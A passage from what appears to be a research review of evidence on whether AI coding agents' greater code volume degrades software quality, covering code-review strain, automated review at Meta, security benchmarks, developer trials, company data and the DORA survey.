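Discussion was more consistently linked to quality. Among components whose changes had all been reviewed, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases with enough data. Reviews faster than 200 lines an hour were linked to more defects in only one release. However, McIntosh and colleagues measured speed by the time from upload to approval, so a reviewer who waited a day and then skimmed the change did not count as fast.

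These links may not be causal. Mockus and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalysed data from an earlier study of this kind and added data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which variables they included in the model, and models without any review measures fitted as well or better. Changes that reviewers didn't discuss tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and such files usually go on to have more. There is fairly good evidence that hurried reviewers find fewer defects, but it is much less clear how many more defects a project ends up with when it reviews less.

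### Reviewers with more to read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* has the most detailed recent record of a team under this pressure. In June 2025 a software company asked its engineers to double their merged pull requests with the help of AI. By April 2026, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Together these figures give a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

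| Human review received | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Pull requests with no human review increased about ninefold. Those with a written comment grew barely faster than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for close review, and the extra pull requests were handled through approvals without comments and automated review. The share of pull requests covered by automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

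The looser checking applied to all code, whether or not AI wrote it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that pull requests from four of the five agents they studied received more comments than people's did. These results are consistent with review being strained by volume rather than by distrust or neglect of agents.

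Changes that received a written review took longer to merge. The slowest tenth of these pull requests took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, at least 114 hours at the peak, and at least about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered only because more changes were merged without a written review.

Quality did not clearly drop, as it should have if reviewers had been catching many serious defects. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and AI-labelled pull requests were not clearly followed by more bug fixes within two weeks than other new work was. Perhaps the company's tests and automated reviewers made up for the missing human attention, or perhaps the reviewers had been approving mostly sound code all along. However, the researchers estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised each developer's bug-fix pull requests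 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of those fixes may have repaired defects that slipped through review, but others may have cleared old bugs, and part of the difference may arise because AI tools write titles that are easier to classify. These measures leave out incidents and any defects that nobody had yet noticed, and the revert share can fall merely because the total number of pull requests is rising. The company's records show that review capacity can run out within a year, but they don't show that defects increase as a result.

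Meta reports similar pressure. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, found that the average change by a human developer had about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier and that each developer made 51% more changes, which is roughly three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

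Nobody appears to have measured how many minutes reviewers spend on each line of agent code, but two rougher measures suggest that the time per line is shrinking. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request in leading open-source AI projects. The gap in comment rates between AI and other pull requests disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor, which also suggests that the decline is not specific to AI pull requests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. In teams that used AI heavily, pull requests took 91% longer to review but were 154% larger, so review time per line fell by about a quarter. The review times probably include waiting,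 so reading time per line could have fallen by more or less than that.

### What maintainers merge

Public pull requests show which changes maintainers accept, but not how closely they read them. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) examined 7,191 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset, all to Python projects with more than 100 stars. Seven in ten had no comments or discussion. The researchers compared each project's code before and after 4,762 of these silent pull requests, all of which maintainers had merged or closed.

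The security scanner Semgrep reported the same number of problems before and after 98.53% of the changes. Total complexity rose in 36.9% of cases and fell in 3.2%. Other quality warnings rose in 30.6% and fell in 9.7%.

The security figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is a net count, so a change that fixes one problem and adds another counts as no change. It also includes pull requests that maintainers rejected. Most changes, whether by people or agents, leave such counts unchanged. Kraishan, using a different method, found no insecure pattern in over 95% of human pull requests. Hasan and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, nor any agent pull requests that people had discussed, so the figures can't show whether a lack of discussion does harm.

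Someone may still have read the code in a silent pull request, since a developer can read an agent's change before opening the pull request and then merge it without comment. Codex made 4,557 of the 4,762 silent pull requests, and maintainers merged about 96% of those. The rejected ones had added quality warnings more often (46.6%) than the merged ones (29.8%), so somebody or something was probably filtering them. Across agents, however, Hasan and colleagues consider the pattern too weak to explain the merge decisions.

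Security fixes ought to get the closest reading. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests for security terms and used a language model to remove false matches, which left 675. Semgrep found at least one new problem in 104 of them (15.4%). Their results by agent and outcome add up as follows:

| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new Semgrep finding |
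|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Merged changes had new findings about as often as rejected ones, so these flaws seem to have had little influence on what maintainers accepted. The samples are small, so the share of changes with new findings could be anywhere from about five percentage points lower among merged changes than among rejected ones to seven points higher. Some findings will be false alarms that maintainers were right to ignore.

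The most common finding was an inefficient search pattern that an attacker could use to stall a program, but nearly all of these were in rejected Copilot pull requests. Merged changes more often allowed path traversal, in which a user reaches a restricted folder by typing a file name such as `../../passwords`. Maintainers closed 38.8% of the rejected pull requests without giving a reason, and another 12.3% lapsed through inactivity, so the rejections are weak evidence of how well reviewers spot security flaws. The study has no human baseline, and its pull requests date from before August 2025.

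Some problems are invisible to anyone who reads only the changed lines. If an agent writes a new function to calculate postage when the shop already has one, the new function may look fine. A year later, somebody corrects a mistake in one copy and forgets the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of redundancy in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents:

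1. Convert every function in the project into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar numbers.
2. Do the same for each function that a pull request adds, leaving out functions that somebody merely moved or renamed.
3. Find the existing function most similar to each new one.
4. Score the pull request by its most similar pair, and average the scores.

The average duplication score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. The gap may overstate how often agents duplicate code, because the score uses only the closest match in each pull request, and a pull request that adds ten functions has more chances of a close match than one that adds two. A pull request that adds none presumably scores zero, so agents could score higher just by adding functions more often. The figures also come from a single project.

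Huang and colleagues then ran reviewers' comments on 3,858 pull requests through a program that labels emotions. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often labeled neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's were more often labeled angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. They conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. The data don't establish this, because a calm comment can still be thorough. They also measured redundancy in only one project, so they can't show that reviewers were calm about the redundant changes. The program learned from general English, so it may label technical phrases such as "kill the process" as angry.

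A reviewer needs to know the rest of the codebase to notice duplicated code, and this gets harder as the project grows. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that reviewers of larger projects more often pointed authors to code outside the change. This increase appeared for both people's and agents' pull requests, with only weak evidence that it was steeper for agents'. If reviewers have less time for each change, this kind of check is probably one of the first they will skip.

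### A vendor's count of issues

CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, compared 470 open-source pull requests in its widely quoted *Our new report* (2025). It found an average of 10.83 issues in the 320 pull requests with signs of AI help, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 in the 150 without such signs. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

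The firm's own review tool appears to have flagged the issues, so the ratio describes what that tool objects to. Its effect on the number could go either way:

- **False alarms on every change would hide part of the gap.** If the tool raised three false alarms on each pull request, whoever wrote it, the real counts would be 7.83 and 3.45, a ratio of 2.3.
- **False alarms on every line would inflate it**, because longer changes would collect more of them.
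- **An AI reviewer may miss the mistakes that AI authors typically make**, which would flatter the AI group.

Even if every issue is real, length matters because CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request. At the company that set out to double its output, the median AI-labelled pull request had 66 lines, 1.6 times the median of 41 for others. A similar difference in CodeRabbit's sample would account for nearly the whole gap. CodeRabbit also counted issues at the review stage, and developers may have fixed some of them before merging. Some of the pull requests classed as human probably involved unmarked AI.

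CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in the result, and its page ends by recommending the company's product. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article that CodeRabbit sponsored, misreports the 470 pull requests as 470 repositories and the issues as bugs. It also reverses one finding, stating that AI was nearly twice as likely to check for errors, when CodeRabbit found that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests.

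The issue count is still useful as a rough measure of reviewers' workload. If each agent pull request brings 1.7 times as many issues, and a project takes on three times as many pull requests, its reviewers have about five times as many issues to sort through.

### Could automated review keep up?

Companies can buy more automated review as volume grows, which they can't easily do with experienced colleagues. Meta's system, RADAR, is the largest published example. It approves a change without a human reviewer only if the change passes several checks in turn:

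1. The change must come from an eligible author or tool, and must not touch certain sensitive code.
2. A model trained to predict production incidents must rate it as low risk.
3. A language model must read it, classify every part as a safe kind of edit, such as removing unused code, and be confident of that.
4. The usual automated tests must pass.

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes.

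That comparison reflects how well RADAR picks changes more than how well it reviews them. In one example from the paper, the risk model can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging the riskiest 10%. The flagged changes would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, before any review. A fair test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. Adams and colleagues at Meta also loosened the risk threshold during the rollout, but they report only overall revert and incident rates, not separate rates for before and after that.

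Selecting easy changes well for automatic approval leaves people more time for the hard ones, but it can offset only some growth in volume. RADAR approves about 60% of eligible changes. If a project's volume quadrupled and automation cleared 60% of all changes, people would still have 1.6 times as much to review as before. To keep their load steady, automation would have to clear 75%, including changes that are harder to judge.

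The greater worry is that the reviewer may miss the same defects as the author. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. Suppose an agent's first draft contains 100 defects, of which the model can recognise 70. If it checks its own work thoroughly, it removes those 70 and submits the other 30. A second copy of the model that can recognise only the same 70 will find none of the remaining defects. A reviewer who also finds 70% of defects, but whose misses are independent of the model's, will find about 21.

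Real pairs of models will fall between these extremes. A fresh copy of the model that wrote the code, without the long conversation behind it, may notice things the author had stopped questioning. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, since much of their training data is the same public code. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, and overall detection rates aren't enough to settle the question. They would also need to measure how many of the defects left in agents' code each reviewer finds, and whether a different model or a person finds others.

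Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same defects. A test that a person wrote from the requirements will fail on an order of exactly 50 even if no model detects the wrong comparison. *Beyond Code Generation* recommends combining such tests with static analysis, review by the people responsible for the code and a trial release to a few users for high-risk changes. The checks that take the least time and computing power can run on every change, while people focus on the changes where a mistake would do the most harm.

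People can also check a sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody understands it. The effort these audits take depends on the sample size, so it need not rise with the volume of code, but a small sample could easily miss rare defects.

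Shared blind spots would also make review records look better than the code warrants. If the author and the reviewer miss the same flaw, the record shows a quick approval and no follow-up until a user or an attacker finds the problem. A company that replaced most of its human review with automated review could have a flat revert rate for months while hidden defects accumulated.

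## Controlled experiments and benchmark tests

Review records leave out defects that nobody noticed. In an experiment, researchers can search for these defects because they set the task and know what a correct answer has to do. They can also give people the same task with and without AI, which removes the differences between projects that complicate the repository studies. Experiments are therefore the best way to find out whether AI-written code is worse on the same task, but they are much less useful for studying extreme volume. Most participants make one or two changes in an afternoon, so no reviewer falls behind and nobody has to maintain a codebase that has doubled in size.

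### Security trials with developers

The two best-known trials used Codex, an early OpenAI model that suggested code and has little in common with the company's current agent of the same name. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 students and professionals worked on security-related tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a linked list, a basic data structure, in C. According to the summary in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), AI help made the students' code more correct and raised the number of serious security mistakes by at most 10%.

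These results differ more in size than in direction, though Kraishan calls them partly conflicting. The tasks may explain the gap, since an assistant has more chances to suggest a dangerous shortcut on a security problem than on a linked list. Neither trial is good evidence about current agents.

Mousavi and colleagues ran a newer trial with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub's Copilot, running GPT-4o, and a different one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. Everyone managed it, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to write a program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail account, with that user's permission. Working code came from 20 of 22 developers with Copilot and 10 of 22 without it, and the average times were 23 and 62 minutes.

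None of the solutions was fully secure, although the researchers had told participants that they would assess security. On the easier task, nobody's code checked that the certificate belonged to the server it was contacting. Copilot made no significant difference to security, but the trial could hardly have shown harm, because developers without Copilot already made nearly every mistake the researchers looked for.

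The Gmail task is a small example of a volume effect. Every working program was insecure with or without Copilot, so the vulnerability rate was the same. But Copilot users produced twice as many working programs, and an attacker can only exploit a program that runs.

### Can other developers extend the code?

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether AI help makes code harder for the next developer to work on. Their two-phase experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professionals. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without AI.

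In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, developers using AI finished the first phase about 31% faster than those without it. A second group then took about as long to extend the AI-assisted code as the unassisted code, and the quality of the result did not differ significantly, so the faster work had no visible downside for the next developer. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

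This result seems to contradict the matched comparisons, in which complexity rose by more than a third after projects adopted AI tools. But the trial covered a single feature, while those projects had built up months of AI-assisted code. Even if each AI-written feature is as easy to extend as a human-written one, a project that adds three times as many features leaves the next developer with more code to search. Borg and colleagues name code bloat as a risk that future studies should examine. They also ran the trial in late 2024, before most developers used agents.

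### Do larger patches carry more risk?

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) tested models and agents working without human help on SWE-bench, a public collection of real GitHub issues paired with the changes that resolved them. They ran three security scanners on the code before and after each AI-written patch, and kept a new finding only if at least two scanners flagged the same file. One researcher then checked every remaining finding by hand.

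Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities across 21,294 issues, compared with 12 in the developers' patches. On the 2,294 issues used to test agents, the developers introduced 2. The comparison favours the developers, because their patches had passed their projects' usual checks before merging and nobody had reviewed the AI's. The agents also resolved only 22% to 34% of the issues, so maintainers would probably have rejected many of their patches.

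| System | Issues tested | Issues with a new vulnerability | Files changed: vulnerable patches vs all | Python lines: vulnerable patches vs all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 131 | 1.72 vs 1.25 | 1,741 vs 2,218 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 2.00 vs 0.98 | 320 vs 524 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 11 | 344 vs 11 | 1,219 vs 1,591 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 5.75 vs 3.02 | 2,104 vs 1,616 |
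| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 1.33 vs 1.07 | 387 vs 1,295 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 1.50 vs 1.46 | 1,591 vs 1,764 |

In every system, vulnerable patches changed more files on average. This fits the older finding that risk per change rises with size but, as in Eclipse and Mozilla, it may only mean that a patch to more files has more chances to go wrong. If 85 of 100 patches change one file, 10 change two and 5 change four, the average is 1.25 files. If every file has the same small chance of a vulnerability, the vulnerable patches will average 1.64 files. Llama's vulnerable patches averaged 1.72, so a constant risk per file could explain nearly all of the difference. The researchers also gave Llama the files that the developer's fix had changed, so its file counts mostly reflect the task.

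The line counts show the opposite pattern in five of the six systems, but they probably don't measure the size of the change. Sajadi and colleagues had Llama write out complete files, so a one-line fix to a 2,000-line file would count as 2,000 lines. The agents' figures seem to have the same problem. AutoCodeRover's patches averaged nearly 1,300 lines and about one file each, far more lines than most bug fixes need. The study therefore provides some evidence that risk rises with the number of files, but almost none on whether it rises with the number of lines.

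Three issues accounted for 35 of OpenHands's 44 vulnerabilities, and for one of them it produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. In another patch, to the web framework Django, OpenHands bypassed the framework's database layer and wrote its own queries, which opened the way to SQL injection. The developers had fixed the same bug by removing a misplaced sorting instruction. In cases this extreme, an enormous patch may be a sign that the agent has gone off track, as well as a source of risk.

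### The same flaw in jobs of different sizes

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested the effect of size more directly by keeping the flaw the same and varying how much code an agent had to write. They started from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. For each one, the agent had to write the missing functions (155 lines on average), the whole files (1,782 lines) or a large part of the project (4,120 lines). The instructions never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack on it.

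Agents produced working code less often on larger jobs, but the share of code that was both working and secure stayed flat or rose for all six models. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original insecure design, while one that builds a whole module chooses its own. On this evidence, an agent is no more likely to make a particular mistake in a long job than in a short one. But the tests checked for only one kind of flaw per job, so they missed any others, which have many more places to occur in a 4,120-line job.

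Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, counted all the scanner findings in 400 small, complete web applications that Claude Code and Codex built from 100 specifications. The average rose modestly, from 14.1 findings in the simplest applications to 20.2 in the most complex. About half the findings came from a scan for faults, such as missing security settings, that an application either has or lacks regardless of its size. Larger applications therefore probably had more findings in total but fewer per line, as in many of the studies of human code.

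The overall scores in these benchmarks are low. Claude Fable 5, the best of Wu and colleagues' six models, produced working and secure code on 25.1% of tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a similar benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 feature requests to Python projects. The agent that most often produced working code did so for 57% of the requests, and its code was both working and secure for 11.8%. These scores don't show that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had first written insecurely, so the developers' original code would score zero. Most of Wu and colleagues' tasks also came from published vulnerabilities.

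Results on SusVibes show how better agents can add more vulnerabilities. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 produced working code for 93% of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 28%. Of its working code, 69% was insecure, down from 79% for the earlier agent. But the share of all requests that ended in working, insecure code rose from 45% to 65%, because the newer agent completed many more requests.

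### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode, a company that sells security-testing tools, publishes the most widely quoted scores. *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written safely or unsafely, and the instructions give no security guidance. Veracode's own scanner then grades the result.

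Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gives an average pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. The best of the new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. Underhill (2026) reports in *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* that the runners-up, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8, both reached 62%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56% and the others 51%.

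| Weakness | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a page runs code that another visitor typed in) | 15% |
| Log injection (a user forges entries in a program's records) | 12% |

The overall average depends heavily on which weaknesses Veracode tested. The pass rate would be 85% with only the first two weaknesses and less than 14% with only the last two. The four rates average 49%, not 56%, so Veracode probably calculated its figures on different sets of models. A scanner may also flag an isolated function as unsafe when the rest of a real program would clean the text before displaying it.

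Small changes in scores between reports mean little, because a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points if it attempts each of the 80 tasks once. Veracode (2025) gave GPT-5 Mini a score of 72%, but that doesn't show that the best models have become worse.

Veracode has a commercial interest in low scores, and its test has no human baseline. Its finding that the pass rate has barely changed is still useful, because it means that better pass rates are not offsetting the effect of higher code volume.

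### Telling agents to be careful

Developers rarely mention security when they ask for code. Only two of the 44 participants in Mousavi and colleagues' trial deliberately raised it. Several teams have tested whether it helps to do so:

| What the researchers added | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence asking for secure code (Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol) | 24.7% working and secure | 46.2% |
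| The same sentence (Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 18.0% working and secure | 19.1% |
| Agent lists likely weaknesses before starting (Zhao and colleagues) | 11.8% working and secure | 14.5% |
| A paragraph of security requirements (Andročec) | 20.1 scanner findings per application | 13.5 |

Zhao and colleagues' baseline already included a general reminder, which may be one reason the extra step added so little. The extra step also cut the share of working solutions from 57% to 50%.

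In Andročec's experiment, the added paragraph roughly halved serious findings in the applications' own code, from 103 to 54. It also doubled the number of outside packages the agents chose to install, and known serious vulnerabilities in those packages rose from 198 to 344. This is a volume effect, but in code the agents did not write. The agents built all 400 applications in 27.8 hours of agent time, producing about 240 findings an hour, although nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit them.

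Security instructions may help less in existing projects than in new ones. *PRECEPT* (2026) tested Codex with different sets of security principles. On short, isolated functions, 81% to 99% of its working code was secure. On SusVibes tasks, which are set in existing projects, the figure was 10.5% to 13.5%, and no set of principles made a significant difference. About half of the 30 SusVibes tasks examined required knowledge of how the project enforced security, which general principles can't supply.

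Attacking an agent's code may improve security more than reminding the agent to write secure code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes a system that attacks each patch before accepting it and sends any successful attack back to the agent, for up to five rounds. The share of secure solutions rose in every configuration the paper reports, and most of the code still worked. The same model wrote and attacked the code, so a model can find some flaws when attacking code that it missed when writing it.

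Wu and colleagues' data also give a rough measure of how much different models' failures overlap. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced a secure solution. If the models had failed independently, the figure would have been about 76%.

### Why randomised trials are getting harder

The ideal test of quality would randomly assign real tasks to developers with and without AI, then count defects for months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found even a simpler version hard to run. Its trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In August 2025 it began a second trial, in which 57 developers submitted tasks from their own projects and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

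Many developers no longer wanted to take part in METR's later trial if they had to do half of their work without AI. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, which made their hours hard to measure. The raw data suggested that AI now made developers somewhat faster, but METR considers the estimate unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

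A trial of code quality would face the same problems, but the direction of the bias would be harder to predict. Developers may withhold the routine work that agents do well, which would make AI look more prone to defects than it is. They may also withhold large jobs they would never attempt by hand, which are the changes most relevant to the question of volume. Some of METR's participants said that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. This suggests such trials should measure quality as well as time.

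The number of tasks needed is another obstacle. A trial would need about 2,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in *Who Finishes the Job?*. The total, about 5,000, is roughly six times the 800 or so tasks in METR's second trial.

METR is considering fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive trials, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. Fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would be less like their usual work. Assigning each developer to one condition would make it harder to recruit people who rely on agents, and would require more participants to detect the same effect.

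Another option is to randomise speed instead of access to AI. Every team would use agents, but a random half would have a monthly limit on merged changes for three months, and then the two halves would swap. Each team would therefore work with the same tools at two different speeds. If changes merged in the unlimited months needed more fixes, even after accounting for their size and purpose, speed would be the likely cause.

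## Company data, incident reports and surveys

Company data can show which code changes led to complaints and outages, whereas experiments end when participants hand in their code. But companies publish little of this data, and many of the published figures come from firms that sell AI tools or products for checking AI's work. The figures also use different denominators, such as developers, deployments and lines of code.

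### How much of the extra code reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the code that developers write with AI ends up in released software. The researchers, at MIT and the Wharton business school, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, supplied confidential records of who used which Copilot tool and when. The researchers identified Claude Code and Codex users from traces in public repositories.

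The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active exactly a year earlier, when far fewer people could have been using an agent undetected. The table shows the average change in developers' weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to their own earlier output.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
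|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable |

Added together, the columns show that a developer who has adopted all three kinds of tool changes about 17 times as many lines as before, makes 2.8 times as many commits and publishes 1.3 times as many releases.

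The averages overstate the growth in total volume because they give every developer the same weight, and the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who had made about 0.4 a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had made about 20.7. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, compared with the average of 109%. Some of the gain may also be unrelated to AI. When the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that involves no AI, adopters made 23% more commits. Docker may make people more productive, but people may also take up new tools when a busy period is starting.

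Although releases rose by only 20%, developers may still be releasing most of the extra code, because each release can contain more of it. Dividing the averages for supervised agents gives 1.7 times as many commits per release (2.09 ÷ 1.20) and seven times as many changed lines (8.41 ÷ 1.20). This calculation is crude because the release figures cover only developers who had published a release before adopting agents, and many websites and services go live without a formal release on GitHub. If it is roughly right, agents are making releases larger, whereas the older switch to rapid release schedules usually made them smaller. If the defect rate per commit stayed the same, each release would then contain 1.7 times as many defective commits.

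Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They fitted it to the autocomplete figures and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the work of checking and assembling it. If human effort stayed the same, even an unlimited supply of code could multiply the next stage's output by no more than

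*(1 − 0.75)^(0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1)) ≈ 1.59,*

where 0.75 is the estimated weight of the previous stage's output. Agents can exceed this limit because they also help with the later stages.

The model implies that faster agents would mostly lengthen the queue of unfinished work without making released software worse, because it treats unreviewed AI output as useless, so its developers never ship code they haven't checked. Real teams do ship unchecked code. The company that tripled its pull requests was merging about a third of them without human review by April 2026.

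Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. In the three stores with usage data, total use of each month's new apps did not rise. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people have not found them. Either way, few people will run into defects in these apps, so bug reports will be a poor measure of the quality of their code.

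### Defect density at a carmaker

GitHub records rarely include a company's own list of defects. *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the internal development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to Copilot. It estimated the assistant's effect on defect density and defect severity with a difference-in-differences design.

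Overall, the assistant did not significantly reduce defect density, but the defects were more severe. Asking it questions in a chat window was associated with higher defect density, while accepting its code completions was associated with lower density. Defects were more severe with both uses.

If the assistant leads developers to write more code, the total number of defects rises even when defect density stays the same, so quality may fall for drivers.

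Average severity can rise without any increase in serious defects. Suppose a team used to have 100 defects, 20 of them serious, and code completion prevents 40 of the minor ones. The team now has 60 defects, still 20 of them serious, so the serious share has risen from a fifth to a third. This could explain the result for completions, where density fell, but not the result for chat, where density and severity both rose.

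Developers may also turn to chat when they are stuck on something difficult and accept completions when they are typing routine code. Part of the difference between chat and completions would then come from the type of work, not the tool. Neither tool is a full coding agent, but the study is still useful evidence that a single average for "AI use" can combine opposite effects.

### What software teams report

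Surveys cover far more companies but rely on what people say about their own teams. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July of that year. DORA's owner, Google, sells AI tools, and the report has commercial sponsors.

DORA measured AI adoption with three questions about the previous three months:

- "how much have you relied on AI at work?"
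- "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work?"
- how often the respondent used AI when facing a problem or a task.

Each respondent tended to give similar answers to all three questions, so DORA combined them into one score. It then compared respondents with higher and lower scores who otherwise had similar traits, surroundings and ways of working.

The survey measures delivery by throughput and instability. Throughput combines how often a team deploys (puts a new version into use), how long a change takes to go live, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. Instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. Both instability measures are therefore rates per deployment.

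Respondents with higher AI scores reported higher throughput and more instability. DORA gives these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another. Instability increased the second most of ten outcomes, after people's sense of their own effectiveness, but DORA's chart only goes up to 0.20. Even an effect of 0.20 would explain only about 4% of the variation between respondents (0.20² = 0.04), so teams that use AI equally heavily must differ a great deal in how stable their software is.

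In the previous year's survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% more instability and 1.5% less throughput. AI adoption has since become associated with higher throughput, but it is still associated with more instability. More deployments and a higher failure rate both increase a team's total number of failures.

The association could arise even if each line of code were as good as before. If a team puts more changes into each deployment, more of its deployments will fail, which is the pattern to expect from Demirer and colleagues' figures. AI may also make urgent repairs so easy that teams release fixes at once instead of waiting for the next planned version, which would raise the share of unplanned deployments even with no new defects.

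The question about trust probably has the opposite effect. Someone whose AI-written code has just caused an outage is likely to trust AI less and so get a lower adoption score, which would weaken the measured link between AI and instability. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these effects, and DORA deliberately describes its results as comparisons between people, not as effects of AI.

Respondents were much more positive about the code itself, with 59% thinking AI had improved their code quality and 10% thinking it had made it worse. DORA suggests that AI helps individual developers, but that testing, review and release processes have yet to adapt. This fits the idea that quality suffers when a team can't check all its code, but DORA didn't test that idea and acknowledges that its data can't explain why instability persisted. It did test whether AI reduces the harm from instability,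 for example by letting teams fix problems faster, and found no evidence that it does.

The survey also mainly covers earlier tools, since 61% of respondents never used AI in "agent mode", where it works without close supervision. DORA's leader, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved before stability, since companies always feel pressure to move faster. If Harvey is right, the link between AI use and instability should weaken as teams gain experience.

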